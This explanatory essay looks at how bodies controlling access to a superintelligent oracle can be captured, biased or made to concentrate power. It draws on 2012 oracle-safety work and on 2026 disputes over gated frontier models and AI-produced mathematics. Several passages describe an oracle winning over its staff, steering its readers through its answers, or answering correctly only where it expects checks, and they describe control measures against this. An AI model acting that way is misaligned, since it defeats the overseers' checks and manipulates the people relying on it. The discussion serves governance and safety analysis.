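# Capture, bias and power concentration in bodies that control access to a superintelligent oracle

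## What an oracle is and what a review body controls

An oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions in text. It affects the world only through people who read its answers and act on them. Researchers have debated the idea since at least 2005, usually assuming that the oracle is a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

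The danger comes partly from the oracle and partly from the people around it, especially those who decide which questions it is asked and who receives its answers. The review body is this group of decision-makers, whether a formal committee or a few engineers who share a password. A query is a question submitted to the review body, both before and after approval.

No superintelligent oracle exists, but developers already question unreleased models and see the answers before anyone else. OpenAI, for example, got the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) from an internal version of its next model.

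### Why limit the questions at all

Part of an oracle's appeal is that people who disagree about most things could agree on what makes a good one. Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, imagines communists, libertarians, religious groups and neo-Nazis each building an autonomous AI that they consider safe. The machines would differ because each group would have to build in its own values. For a safe oracle, they would all specify that it stay in its box and answer accurately. Armstrong roughly measures the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of a thing. A group's values take a very long description, which the builder of an oracle can leave out. He adds that readers need not take the measure too literally.

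This seems right as a claim about the machine. But an accurate oracle would help a poisoner as readily as a doctor, and the groups on Armstrong's list would probably disagree again as soon as they had to choose what to ask it.

Bostrom (2005), in the mailing-list post *Re: Passive AI*, wrote that those who could ask an oracle questions would hold a very powerful position, and that the right to ask would have to have limits, since a terrorist might ask for the best way to destroy the world. He did not say who should set the limits. He thought it might be hard to secure the best arrangement, and pointed out that the same difficulty applies to any first powerful AI, whoever builds it. He was answering Michael Wilson, another contributor to the list, who thought it hopelessly naive to make an oracle generally available, because some user would soon ask it how to build a more dangerous AI for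 private ends. Bostrom replied that unwise askers would presumably otherwise build the dangerous system directly. This argument applies to the people who built the oracle, but not to a stranger who could not build such a system without the oracle's answers.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom remarked that an oracle might be misused even if it works as intended, a point repeated in the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*. Even if engineers solved every technical problem, so that the oracle was truthful and never tried to leave its box, its operators would still hold an enormous source of power. Restricting the oracle to answers does not cap that power, because it can stand in for an AI that acts if a person asks it for the steps and then carries them out.

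In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, contrasted the oracle with an AI that acts in the world and fully shares human values. Such an AI would manage the consequences of its actions. He asked whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers at all, and whether it cares about them as the asker would. If it does not, whoever chooses the questions has to manage those consequences. Yudkowsky had little confidence in human minds directing powers that no human could have invented. His essay, Bostrom's post and Armstrong's comparison are all arguments, and none of them reports a test.

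### The 2012 rules for questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom treat the people who run an oracle as its weak point. Builders can isolate the machine behind thick walls and cut its cables, but the staff still have ambitions, and the oracle might win them over. Their paper does not cover the design of institutions, including who should sit on a review body or who should appoint it, but it does propose rules for the questions people put to the oracle. These rules also come from reasoning about a machine that nobody has built, so they are untested.

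The paper's distinction between predictions and problems helps explain the rules. A prediction answers the question "what would happen if we did this?", so a human has already picked the action and the oracle only predicts its consequences. A problem is a question like "how can we achieve that?", which the oracle answers by searching through possible actions, including ones no human has thought of, and returning one. Wilson worried in 2005 that anyone who asks for a plan in this way lets the oracle reshape the world through them.

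Somebody with permission to ask only for predictions can still use the oracle to choose a plan. They can submit plan A, then plan B, and after several hundred forecasts choose the one with the best forecast, without ever asking for a plan. The search covers only plans that people came up with, which is some protection, but reviewers who look at queries one at a time would not notice the search.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom would forbid questions whose answers give the designers great power at other people's expense. Few would object to this, but a rule against "great" power can miss power gained in small steps. Each forecast that earns its readers a modest profit would be allowed, so someone has to track the total advantage they gain over many answers.

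They would also have the designers publish a list of questions before they build the oracle. At that stage nobody knows any answers, so nobody can shape the list around a discovery, and outsiders can object while it is still easy to do so. Any later question that isn't on the list visibly breaks a promise. But the list cannot include follow-up questions prompted by the oracle's first answers, or questions about a disease that appears two years later. A body that cannot add such questions will waste much of the oracle's potential, but if it can add questions freely, the list no longer limits what it asks.

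Approval would need a supermajority, such as nine-tenths. On a panel of ten, an outsider would have to win over nine members to force a bad query through, but only two to block a good one. The rule therefore protects well against reckless use but poorly against obstruction, and any two members could demand something in return for their votes. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether approving a bad query would do more harm than blocking a good one. It probably would for a question about a new pathogen, but may not for one about a cancer drug.

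Finally, the three authors prefer questions whose answers people can check, and solutions that people can reverse. Armstrong's companion paper describes a way to check answers by asking the oracle only questions that humans could solve given enough time, waiting until it has answered, and then exhaustively testing a random selection of the answers. The selection comes last because an oracle that could work out which answers would be tested might behave well on those alone. He suggests testing a thousand or so. If all thousand were correct, the error rate across the whole set would be below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This estimate applies only to the kind of question in the set. It doesn't extend to questions that humans can't check, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a superintelligence.

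### One drug-trial forecast, five decisions

Suppose that a company is running a large trial of a heart drug, with results due in two years. Someone asks the oracle how likely the trial is to show fewer deaths among patients who take the drug. The answer would be a prediction that can be checked against the trial's results, and it would not give anyone military power. An early list of allowed queries could hardly have named the drug, but it could have allowed forecasts of medical trials as a class. The query therefore looks like an easy case, but five decisions still have to be made before the public can benefit from it.

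Someone must first have the right to submit a query. The manufacturer, a rival, a regulator and a patients' group would each word the question differently, and some would ask a different one. If only manufacturers may submit, the oracle will make forecasts about many patented drugs and perhaps never be asked about a cheap old one that no company owns. This can happen without any dishonesty, and critics would have no rejected application to find. If only one government's ministries or one company's clients may submit, that small group has exclusive access to a capability that nobody else has. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, raised the present-day version of this problem in Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026). He asked why AI companies should decide who uses their strongest models, and pointed to the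 particle-physics laboratory CERN, where a research board advised by scientific committees decides. The oracle may also, in effect, submit a query itself by ending a forecast with a hint that a related compound deserves a look.

The query then goes to whoever approves it, and the obvious fear at this stage is capture. Capture means that a body set up to serve the public comes to serve a company, a party, a state or its own members. For example, a panel that depends on fees from drug companies could gradually stop refusing their queries. Self-dealing is more personal, as when a member who works for the rival firm votes to refuse or allow the forecast because doing so would help that firm.

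An honest panel can fail too. In groupthink, members of a cohesive group suppress their doubts to agree. In correlated failure, several members go wrong together because of a shared cause, such as one appointer or one source of information. Suppose each of ten members would wrongly approve a harmful query half the time. If they judge independently, the query passes under the nine-tenths rule in about 1 case in 93. If they all rely on the same staff briefing, and the briefing is wrong half the time, the rule gives no protection and the query passes in 1 case in 2.

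When a review body approves a question, it also decides what form the answer can take. Armstrong suggests limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which carries at most about 1.6 bits of information per answer and so gives the oracle little room to influence the reader. But a cardiologist can't tell from a "yes" whether the chance of success is 55 percent or 95. A probability to three decimal places carries about ten bits, and doctors will also want the reasons, which may run to pages. Each added detail makes the forecast more useful but also gives the oracle more room to influence the reader.

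Somebody then reads the answer, say 4 percent, before anyone else. That person has foreknowledge, which means knowing an answer before the people it affects. Here those people are the company's shareholders, its staff and the patients in the trial. Selling the shares before the number is public would be front-running, or acting on foreknowledge. A technician with access to the screen could do this as easily as a panel member, so a rule that binds only the panel is too narrow. The first reader can also misread the answer. Four percent is the chance that this trial will show fewer deaths, and a drug that works can fail a trial that is too small or too short. If the first reader writes in a summary that "the drug does not work", everyone who relies on it may repeat the mistake.

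Publishing the forecast could disrupt the trial. Patients who hear of a 4 percent chance of success may drop out, and the company may stop the study. Nobody would then learn whether the forecast was right, although the panel approved the answer partly because it could be checked later. If the forecast is withheld, patients go on taking a drug that, according to the best available forecast, will probably show no benefit. Reasonable people could decide this either way. A captured body would decide according to whose drug it was, publishing the hopeful forecasts and withholding the rest, which would give the public a false picture even if every published forecast was accurate.

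An oracle may also give a hazardous answer, meaning a true answer that could do serious harm if it spread. The usual example is a way to break widely used encryption; here it might be a passage in the oracle's reasoning that explains how a small change to the compound makes a poison. Somebody must have the authority to withhold that passage, and they could use the same authority to withhold something embarrassing. Outside advice restrains such a person only to a limited extent. For example, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) gave AI companies its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), but has no decision-making power at any of them.

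The last decision is who keeps the query log, the record of what people asked, who approved it and what the oracle answered. Armstrong's random checks depend on this log because the checkers need a complete set of answers to draw from. The log is also needed for any defence against a company that submits its forecast in twenty wordings and shows the regulator the most flattering reply. Developers' present disclosure habits are not encouraging. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no count of failed attempts when it announced its ten results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company later released 722 manuscripts with figures on how many problems it had tried, but left out the prompts.

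A review body that keeps its own log can alter it. A cryptographic commitment, which is a published code that fixes a secret text without revealing it, makes that harder because later changes can be detected. The body could publish one every evening and still keep the drug forecast confidential for as long as the trial needs. But the code cannot detect a query that nobody logged. Catching those queries requires a record made by the machine, or by someone who can see every query that reaches it and does not report to the people asking.

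## The case for a gate run by the developer or by government

The companies that run today's strongest models can already see most of the queries sent to those models. Anthropic keeps customers' data from one of its Claude models, Fable 5, for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. These companies can also decide who may query a model at all, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. That summer, the United States government began to make some of these decisions itself.

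These arrangements are the closest existing equivalent to a review body for an oracle, but the resemblance is limited because they mostly choose users and let those users decide what to ask. The evidence about them consists of company announcements, a presidential order, news reports that rely partly on unnamed sources, and statements by people with a stake in the outcome. None of it measures how often gatekeepers wrongly admit or reject organisations.

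### Who got in, and how

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company kept it from the public and gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme for defending important software. The programme's home page, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Participants were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers did, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

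Access was by invitation only, with no way to sign up, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by the software vendor WaveSpeed. An organisation that Anthropic overlooked therefore had no refusal to appeal.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each maintained software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

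OpenAI takes applications for access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that it released to business customers in the United States on 16 April. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific as early users. Applicants had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff on secure systems. OpenAI's *Request access* form also required them to name a person accountable for safety. According to the form, a member of OpenAI's team would review each submission. In September the company opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

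Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, comes closer to controlling the questions themselves. It has two levels of approval, Blue for everyday defensive work and Red for advanced security testing. The model refuses fewer requests at higher levels, so an engineer at a firm with Red approval can get answers that an ordinary customer using the same model can't. OpenAI weighs the risk and each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and buying a contract does not guarantee access to either level.

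A refused applicant has little recourse. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* advises applicants to follow the instructions in the decision notice and to contact customer support if the next step is unclear. Neither that page nor the help page for Daybreak mentions an appeal to anyone outside the company.

### The arguments from hazard and speed

Anthropic's argument begins with the fact that a model that finds a software flaw for someone who will repair it can also find it for an attacker. In June the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no one else who did. It therefore wanted maintainers of important software to have a head start.

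Concluding that Anthropic should be the one to pick them requires a further premise, either that the developer understands the hazard best or that it can act before anyone else could.

Some evidence supports the claim about speed. Within about two months, some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The federal government then took about as long, from early June to early August, to write a framework for examining models before release. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar case for GPT-Rosalind in an April TIME article, relayed by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, saying that admitting trusted partners lets the company give verified users more capable systems sooner.

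But a government can also act quickly when it only needs to stop something. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the government blocked foreign access to Fable 5 three days after Anthropic launched it. With an oracle, speed would matter most in the first minutes after a hazardous answer appeared, when the operator might be the only party able to keep it from spreading. That is a good reason to let the developer withhold an answer immediately, but a much weaker reason to let it decide, over weeks, who may question the oracle.

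How well a developer understands the hazard depends on the field. James Diggans, who works on biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told TIME that cyber risk is easy to measure because developers can test whether a model breaks into existing systems, whereas biological research takes longer and has many more steps. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology added that there is far less data on biological attacks than on cyberattacks. The argument from knowledge is therefore stronger for Mythos than for GPT-Rosalind. It would be weaker still for a superintelligent oracle, because its developer would have no earlier cases to learn from.

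Anthropic has acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By June it had admitted or announced about 200 organisations, on the order of one in a thousand. It also wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying and repairing them, which people have to do. If the favoured organisations cannot do this work in time, their head start is worth less.

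### The argument from accountability

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compared the developers' choices to pollution. He told TIME that the government, not companies, decides how much poison may go into his child's drinking water, though he allowed that people can argue about whether the government does the job well. His point was that powers should be separated, so that the party that profits from a hazard does not also set the limit on it.

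This argument holds even if the companies are honest and well informed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, thought the developers were restricting their models out of genuine worry, but still could not see how government could avoid getting involved. If Anthropic makes bad choices about access, the people left exposed cannot vote it out and may not even be its customers.

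However, the water comparison supports only a public authority that is open to scrutiny and legal challenge. A water regulator publishes its limits, and a company that disagrees with them can go to court. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, drew a similar distinction when she said that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She was criticizing the national security apparatus (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

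*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes an arrangement of this kind. Congress would give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model. The law would require disclosure and allow court review each time an administration used the power, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision.

### The US government's role, June to December 2026

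The United States adopted a less orderly arrangement. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump directed officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The government would also help to select those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. The order disclaims mandatory licensing. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so an organisation left off a partner list could not rely on the order to challenge the decision.

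Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was open only to vetted partners. Fable 5 was a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, which the public had been using for three days. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company shut off both models for everyone to comply.

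Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. The government's evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger.

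Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies on 26 June, then lifted the controls on 30 June. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, the government reversed course after Anthropic agreed to guardrails against the abuse of Fable 5's cyber capabilities. The two sides had in effect negotiated a release condition, although no published rule described one.

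OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch for its new model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it widened the release only after the administration agreed in July. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default". Accounts differ on how far the government chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, while PYMNTS described them as organisations that the White House had approved.

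The disagreement widened on 17 July, when CNBC published *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. One source said future partner lists would need explicit government approval. Another account in the report tied this power to Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

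The text of the June order does not fully fit either version. It has the clearinghouse coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs, but gives it no say over who may use a model. A separate section, however, provides for officials to help select trusted partners. The government certainly gave at least one approval. According to a notice on Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations "following the US government’s approval". That approval came under export controls, which are binding, so it does not prove that the White House has a veto under the voluntary framework. It does show why a developer might treat a voluntary request as mandatory.

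In early August the administration and the leading companies agreed on the framework, which the administration decided not to publish. Nolan's sources said it covered closed models that had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Models whose weights anyone can download appeared to fall outside it. Several officials would run the review together, so even a company that knew the rules might not know whom to hold responsible. On 9 September, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups asked the president to release the text.

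The emphasis then moved back towards the companies on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. It declares that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. As reported, none of these four decides who may use a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

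Trump said at the signing that he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, and on 4 October he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the signatories had agreed to set up their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. These auditors could in principle examine how a company admits users, but their announced duties are to check whether its safeguards work.

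Developers still operate the gates. In late November, OpenAI's help pages described reviews by OpenAI and did not mention government clearance. Anthropic had continued to limit its Mythos models to organisations it called vetted. Officials may also check the names first, depending on a framework that the public has not seen.

### Concessions and objections

The two camps have moved closer together than their quarrel in June suggests. Both accept that some capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone, and that an identifiable party must answer for each decision. Anthropic protested against the block, but wrote that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress, a fierce critic of this administration, acknowledged that the action against Mythos may have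 been legitimate, and that a different administration might have done the same. The White House says that release decisions belong to the companies. The two camps still disagree about who should pick the users from day to day, and who should decide while no statute exists.

Supporters of public authority object that a developer has a stake in its own decisions about access. CNBC noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had often admitted major business customers, and three of Glasswing's launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to the model through their cloud services. There may be a legitimate reason for this, since the largest customers also maintain software that everyone depends on. But outsiders cannot tell whether a firm was admitted for its importance or for its business, because the announcements list criteria without explaining individual choices. The criteria may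 also favour some applicants unintentionally. Batalis pointed out that it is harder to define a legitimate researcher outside American institutions, and OpenAI's separate route for academic laboratories is open only to those at US universities.

OpenAI has objected to a central gate, writing in a passage that CyberScoop quoted that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This is a little at odds with its own programme, in which OpenAI reviews every applicant. The objection is more persuasive as an argument for several gates, so that a hospital refused by one developer can try another. If there were only one superintelligent oracle, the hospital would have no second developer to try. A government that controlled every developer's access list would remove that alternative even now.

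The main objections to the government's gate in 2026 are its secrecy and unpredictability. The Center for American Progress imagined an administration that quietly named the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and left out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such capture by officials, but under an unpublished framework no outsider could check for it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made a sensible distinction in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026): there may be good reasons to classify the test for dangerous models, but none to hide how the programme works. Chatham House also pointed to the harm caused by sudden changes. The European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer.

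Both gatekeepers also use the models they control access to. Anthropic had Mythos before any partner did. The NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers, reportedly uses Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, with help from Anthropic's engineers. Under the framework as Nolan described it, the government could examine a model for up to 30 days while the company's own staff had limited access. That looks like a reasonable precaution for an ordinary model, but with an oracle it could give one government exclusive access for a month. Much of the value of the answers might be gone by the time anyone else could ask.

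Delay also uses up the advantage a gate is supposed to protect. TIME reported that Epoch AI, a research institute, has found that freely downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by three to seven months. A 30-day review would take between a seventh and a third of that lead, when defenders could have been repairing software. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on the day of CNBC's report, and the model largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, took the release as a warning that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". Sacks was objecting to government limits, but a list kept by Anthropic or OpenAI would not have stopped Moonshot either.

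## The case for sharing access widely or refusing to use such a system

Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House quarrelled over who should control access, but other people would trust none of them with it. Some want many parties to have access, so that each can check the rest. Others think nobody should use such a system while the rest of the world cannot. Mathematicians made both arguments in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI put about 4,000 problems to a model that nobody outside the company could use. The company chose the questions, saw the answers first and decided which to publish. This is the closest existing case to a privately controlled oracle, although outsiders can check most mathematical answers and few are dangerous.

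### Many askers instead of one

The argument for wide access is that exclusive access is dangerous whoever has it, because an honest company can get a new owner and an honest government can lose an election. Sharing access limits what any one holder could do with the system, including seizing power. It would also make some ordinary abuses pointless, even if the people asking were dishonest, as long as they wanted different things. If the regulator, a rival firm and a patients' group could all ask about the heart drug, its manufacturer would gain little by showing only the most flattering forecast. Nor could anyone make much money from a forecast of 4 percent if every other trader could get it.

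These are predictions about a machine that does not exist, but scientists already use the same check when they replicate each other's work. OpenAI said that nearly every paper it released in October came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI released the model and others could replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A computer can check a proof without access to the model that produced it, but outsiders need that access to check how easily the model finds such proofs, which a government or a rival laboratory would want to know.

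People who call for sharing may mean different things. A company can share the oracle's answers but choose the questions itself. It can also let outsiders ask questions but keep the power to cut them off, as Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 customer in June. Only several independently built oracles, or one whose weights anyone can download, would remove that power. However, nobody can recall downloaded weights after finding a hazard.

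Answers alone may not be very useful to the people who receive them. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November, runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, or about 250,000 pages, and hundreds or thousands of specialists are trying to understand it, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, complained in the article that the ideas in the AI proofs she had examined were hard to find. Readers with access to the model could at least ask it to explain the proof.

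AGMAI, the advisory group of mathematicians, wanted outsiders to be able to use the models. Capucci (2026), a mathematician who welcomed the group's advice, summarised its view that the companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, wrote that the group's reason was to avoid a hierarchy in world science.

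### Leaving the system unquestioned

AGMAI opened its recommendations with a more drastic request, that the companies "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", since the wider scientific community could not use those models.

One reason to refuse to use a superintelligent oracle is that questioning it privately can harm people who never get to ask. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to finish it first. Researchers then have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science. A superintelligent oracle could give people in every field the same reason for secrecy.

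Refusing to use the oracle also removes the need to trust a review body, because no one has foreknowledge or can choose questions to suit a client. Since the refusal lasts only until others have access, a company that wants to use its own system has a reason to share it.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, gave another reason in an open letter of 11 September. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the letter as calling solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared the AI's results to dropping someone on the summit of Everest instead of having them climb it. This objection is a reason to want slower and better explained answers, but only a weak reason to abstain until access is equal, because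 it would remain even if every mathematician had the model.

Refusing to use a superintelligent oracle means giving up its answers. András Juhász of Oxford argued in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand their subject, but should not preserve unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working. He wanted public knowledge to grow, whether people or AI made the discoveries. His point would be stronger for medicine, because patients often can't wait for an answer the way mathematicians can. Outsiders also have no way to confirm that a company is abstaining, because they cannot see what its staff ask an unreleased model.

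### How the mathematics dispute began

Unequal access worried mathematicians before OpenAI's autumn results. In June 2026 a working group of 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* in The Indian Express, the group warned that universities and funders might start to reward the use of AI for its own sake. That would leave out researchers who lack access or who don't want to depend on companies whose values they don't share. The group also feared that research would drift towards questions that suit AI. The same drift could affect the questions people put to an oracle, even if the body controlling access never rejected a query.

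OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 8 September the company announced that the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem with AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

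Buckmaster worried that OpenAI's team had seen the work he did with Codex, an OpenAI product. According to an editorial in The Guardian, OpenAI denied that it had accessed this material directly, but could not rule out that data from his use of its products had helped improve the model. Whatever happened, the episode shows a weakness in sharing access to a machine that one company still runs, since the owner may learn from outsiders' questions what they are about to discover.

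In a letter three days later, the Fields medallists objected to companies using famous open problems as benchmarks to compare the strength of models. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by 22 September. Hindustan Times asked whether the signatories were simply afraid for their own position, and compared their fears with earlier ones about ballpoint pens and calculators, most of which proved unfounded. Juhász openly counted himself among those who feared for their jobs. Mathematicians and companies both have a stake in the outcome, but that doesn't determine whether either side is right about access.

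### An advisory group without a veto

On 21 September OpenAI announced that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not say which ones. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) introduced itself the same day. OpenAI had earlier approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of AGMAI's nine members, said they declined because they did not want "any special relationship with OpenAI", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). But the group's website, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, says the mathematicians decided, in agreement with OpenAI, to form an independent group, and then invited the others to join.

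The nine members of AGMAI take no payment, publish their recommendations and offer them to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that only the members take part in their conversations. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group and provides technical and legal support. The members had signed nothing that limited what they could say in public or whose advice they could seek, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements".

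Hairer did not spell out those requirements. They may be quite reasonable, but they mean that outsiders cannot tell what a company has shown the group, and a member who learns something troubling in confidence may be unable to warn anyone. The members seem financially independent, since no company can threaten to stop paying them, but they still depend on the companies for information. OpenAI's needs also determined the group's first task, which was to advise on the release of results that the company already had.

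AGMAI advises on the release of answers but does not approve questions. OpenAI had its model and more than 100 of the answers before the group went public. What followed is therefore evidence of how far unpaid outside advice can change a company's conduct, but almost none of how a review body would behave if it could refuse a query, because nobody had a reason to bribe or flatter AGMAI for permission.

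Hairer also acknowledged that the group's nine members are not a representative sample of mathematicians and that the companies can ignore them. He expected the companies to spin whatever the group said. He joined partly because he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain afterwards. In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that advice would help, because companies with the slightest interest in academic standards could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help meet them.

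AGMAI asked mathematicians how a company could release results responsibly, and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September and reported that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported them. A plurality can be less than half, and people who reply may hold stronger views than those who don't. The request to stop testing is in the opening paragraph, outside the numbered recommendations, so the reported support may not include it.

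Most of the recommendations deal with papers that nobody yet understands. AGMAI wanted the company to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, credit them, and have a model rewrite each proof in the usual style of a mathematical paper. It also wanted the company to pay for the work of understanding the results. Existing nonprofit institutions would distribute this money, so that neither the company nor AGMAI could choose the recipients.

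### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, about one group for every eleven problems it had tried. International Business Times reported that these were the results the company judged significant enough to publish. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on AGMAI's advice. OpenAI's conduct, as described by the company, Engadget and International Business Times, only partly matched that advice.

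| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Continued |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while exploring alternatives hosted by the community |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Withheld both |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published 10 summaries |
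| Give the time and estimated cost of each result | Gave an average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Provide computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | Provided them for many results |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems it attempted |
| Pay for work on understanding the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

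OpenAI accepted much of the advice on presentation but refused the one request that would have limited its questions. Outsiders could not repeat its work because they had neither the prompts nor the model. Even so, AGMAI's name helped the release. Engadget wrote that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reported that it had not endorsed them. The second account fits the group's stated role much better. An advisory body can apparently lend its authority to answers it never approved, even if all its members speak carefully.

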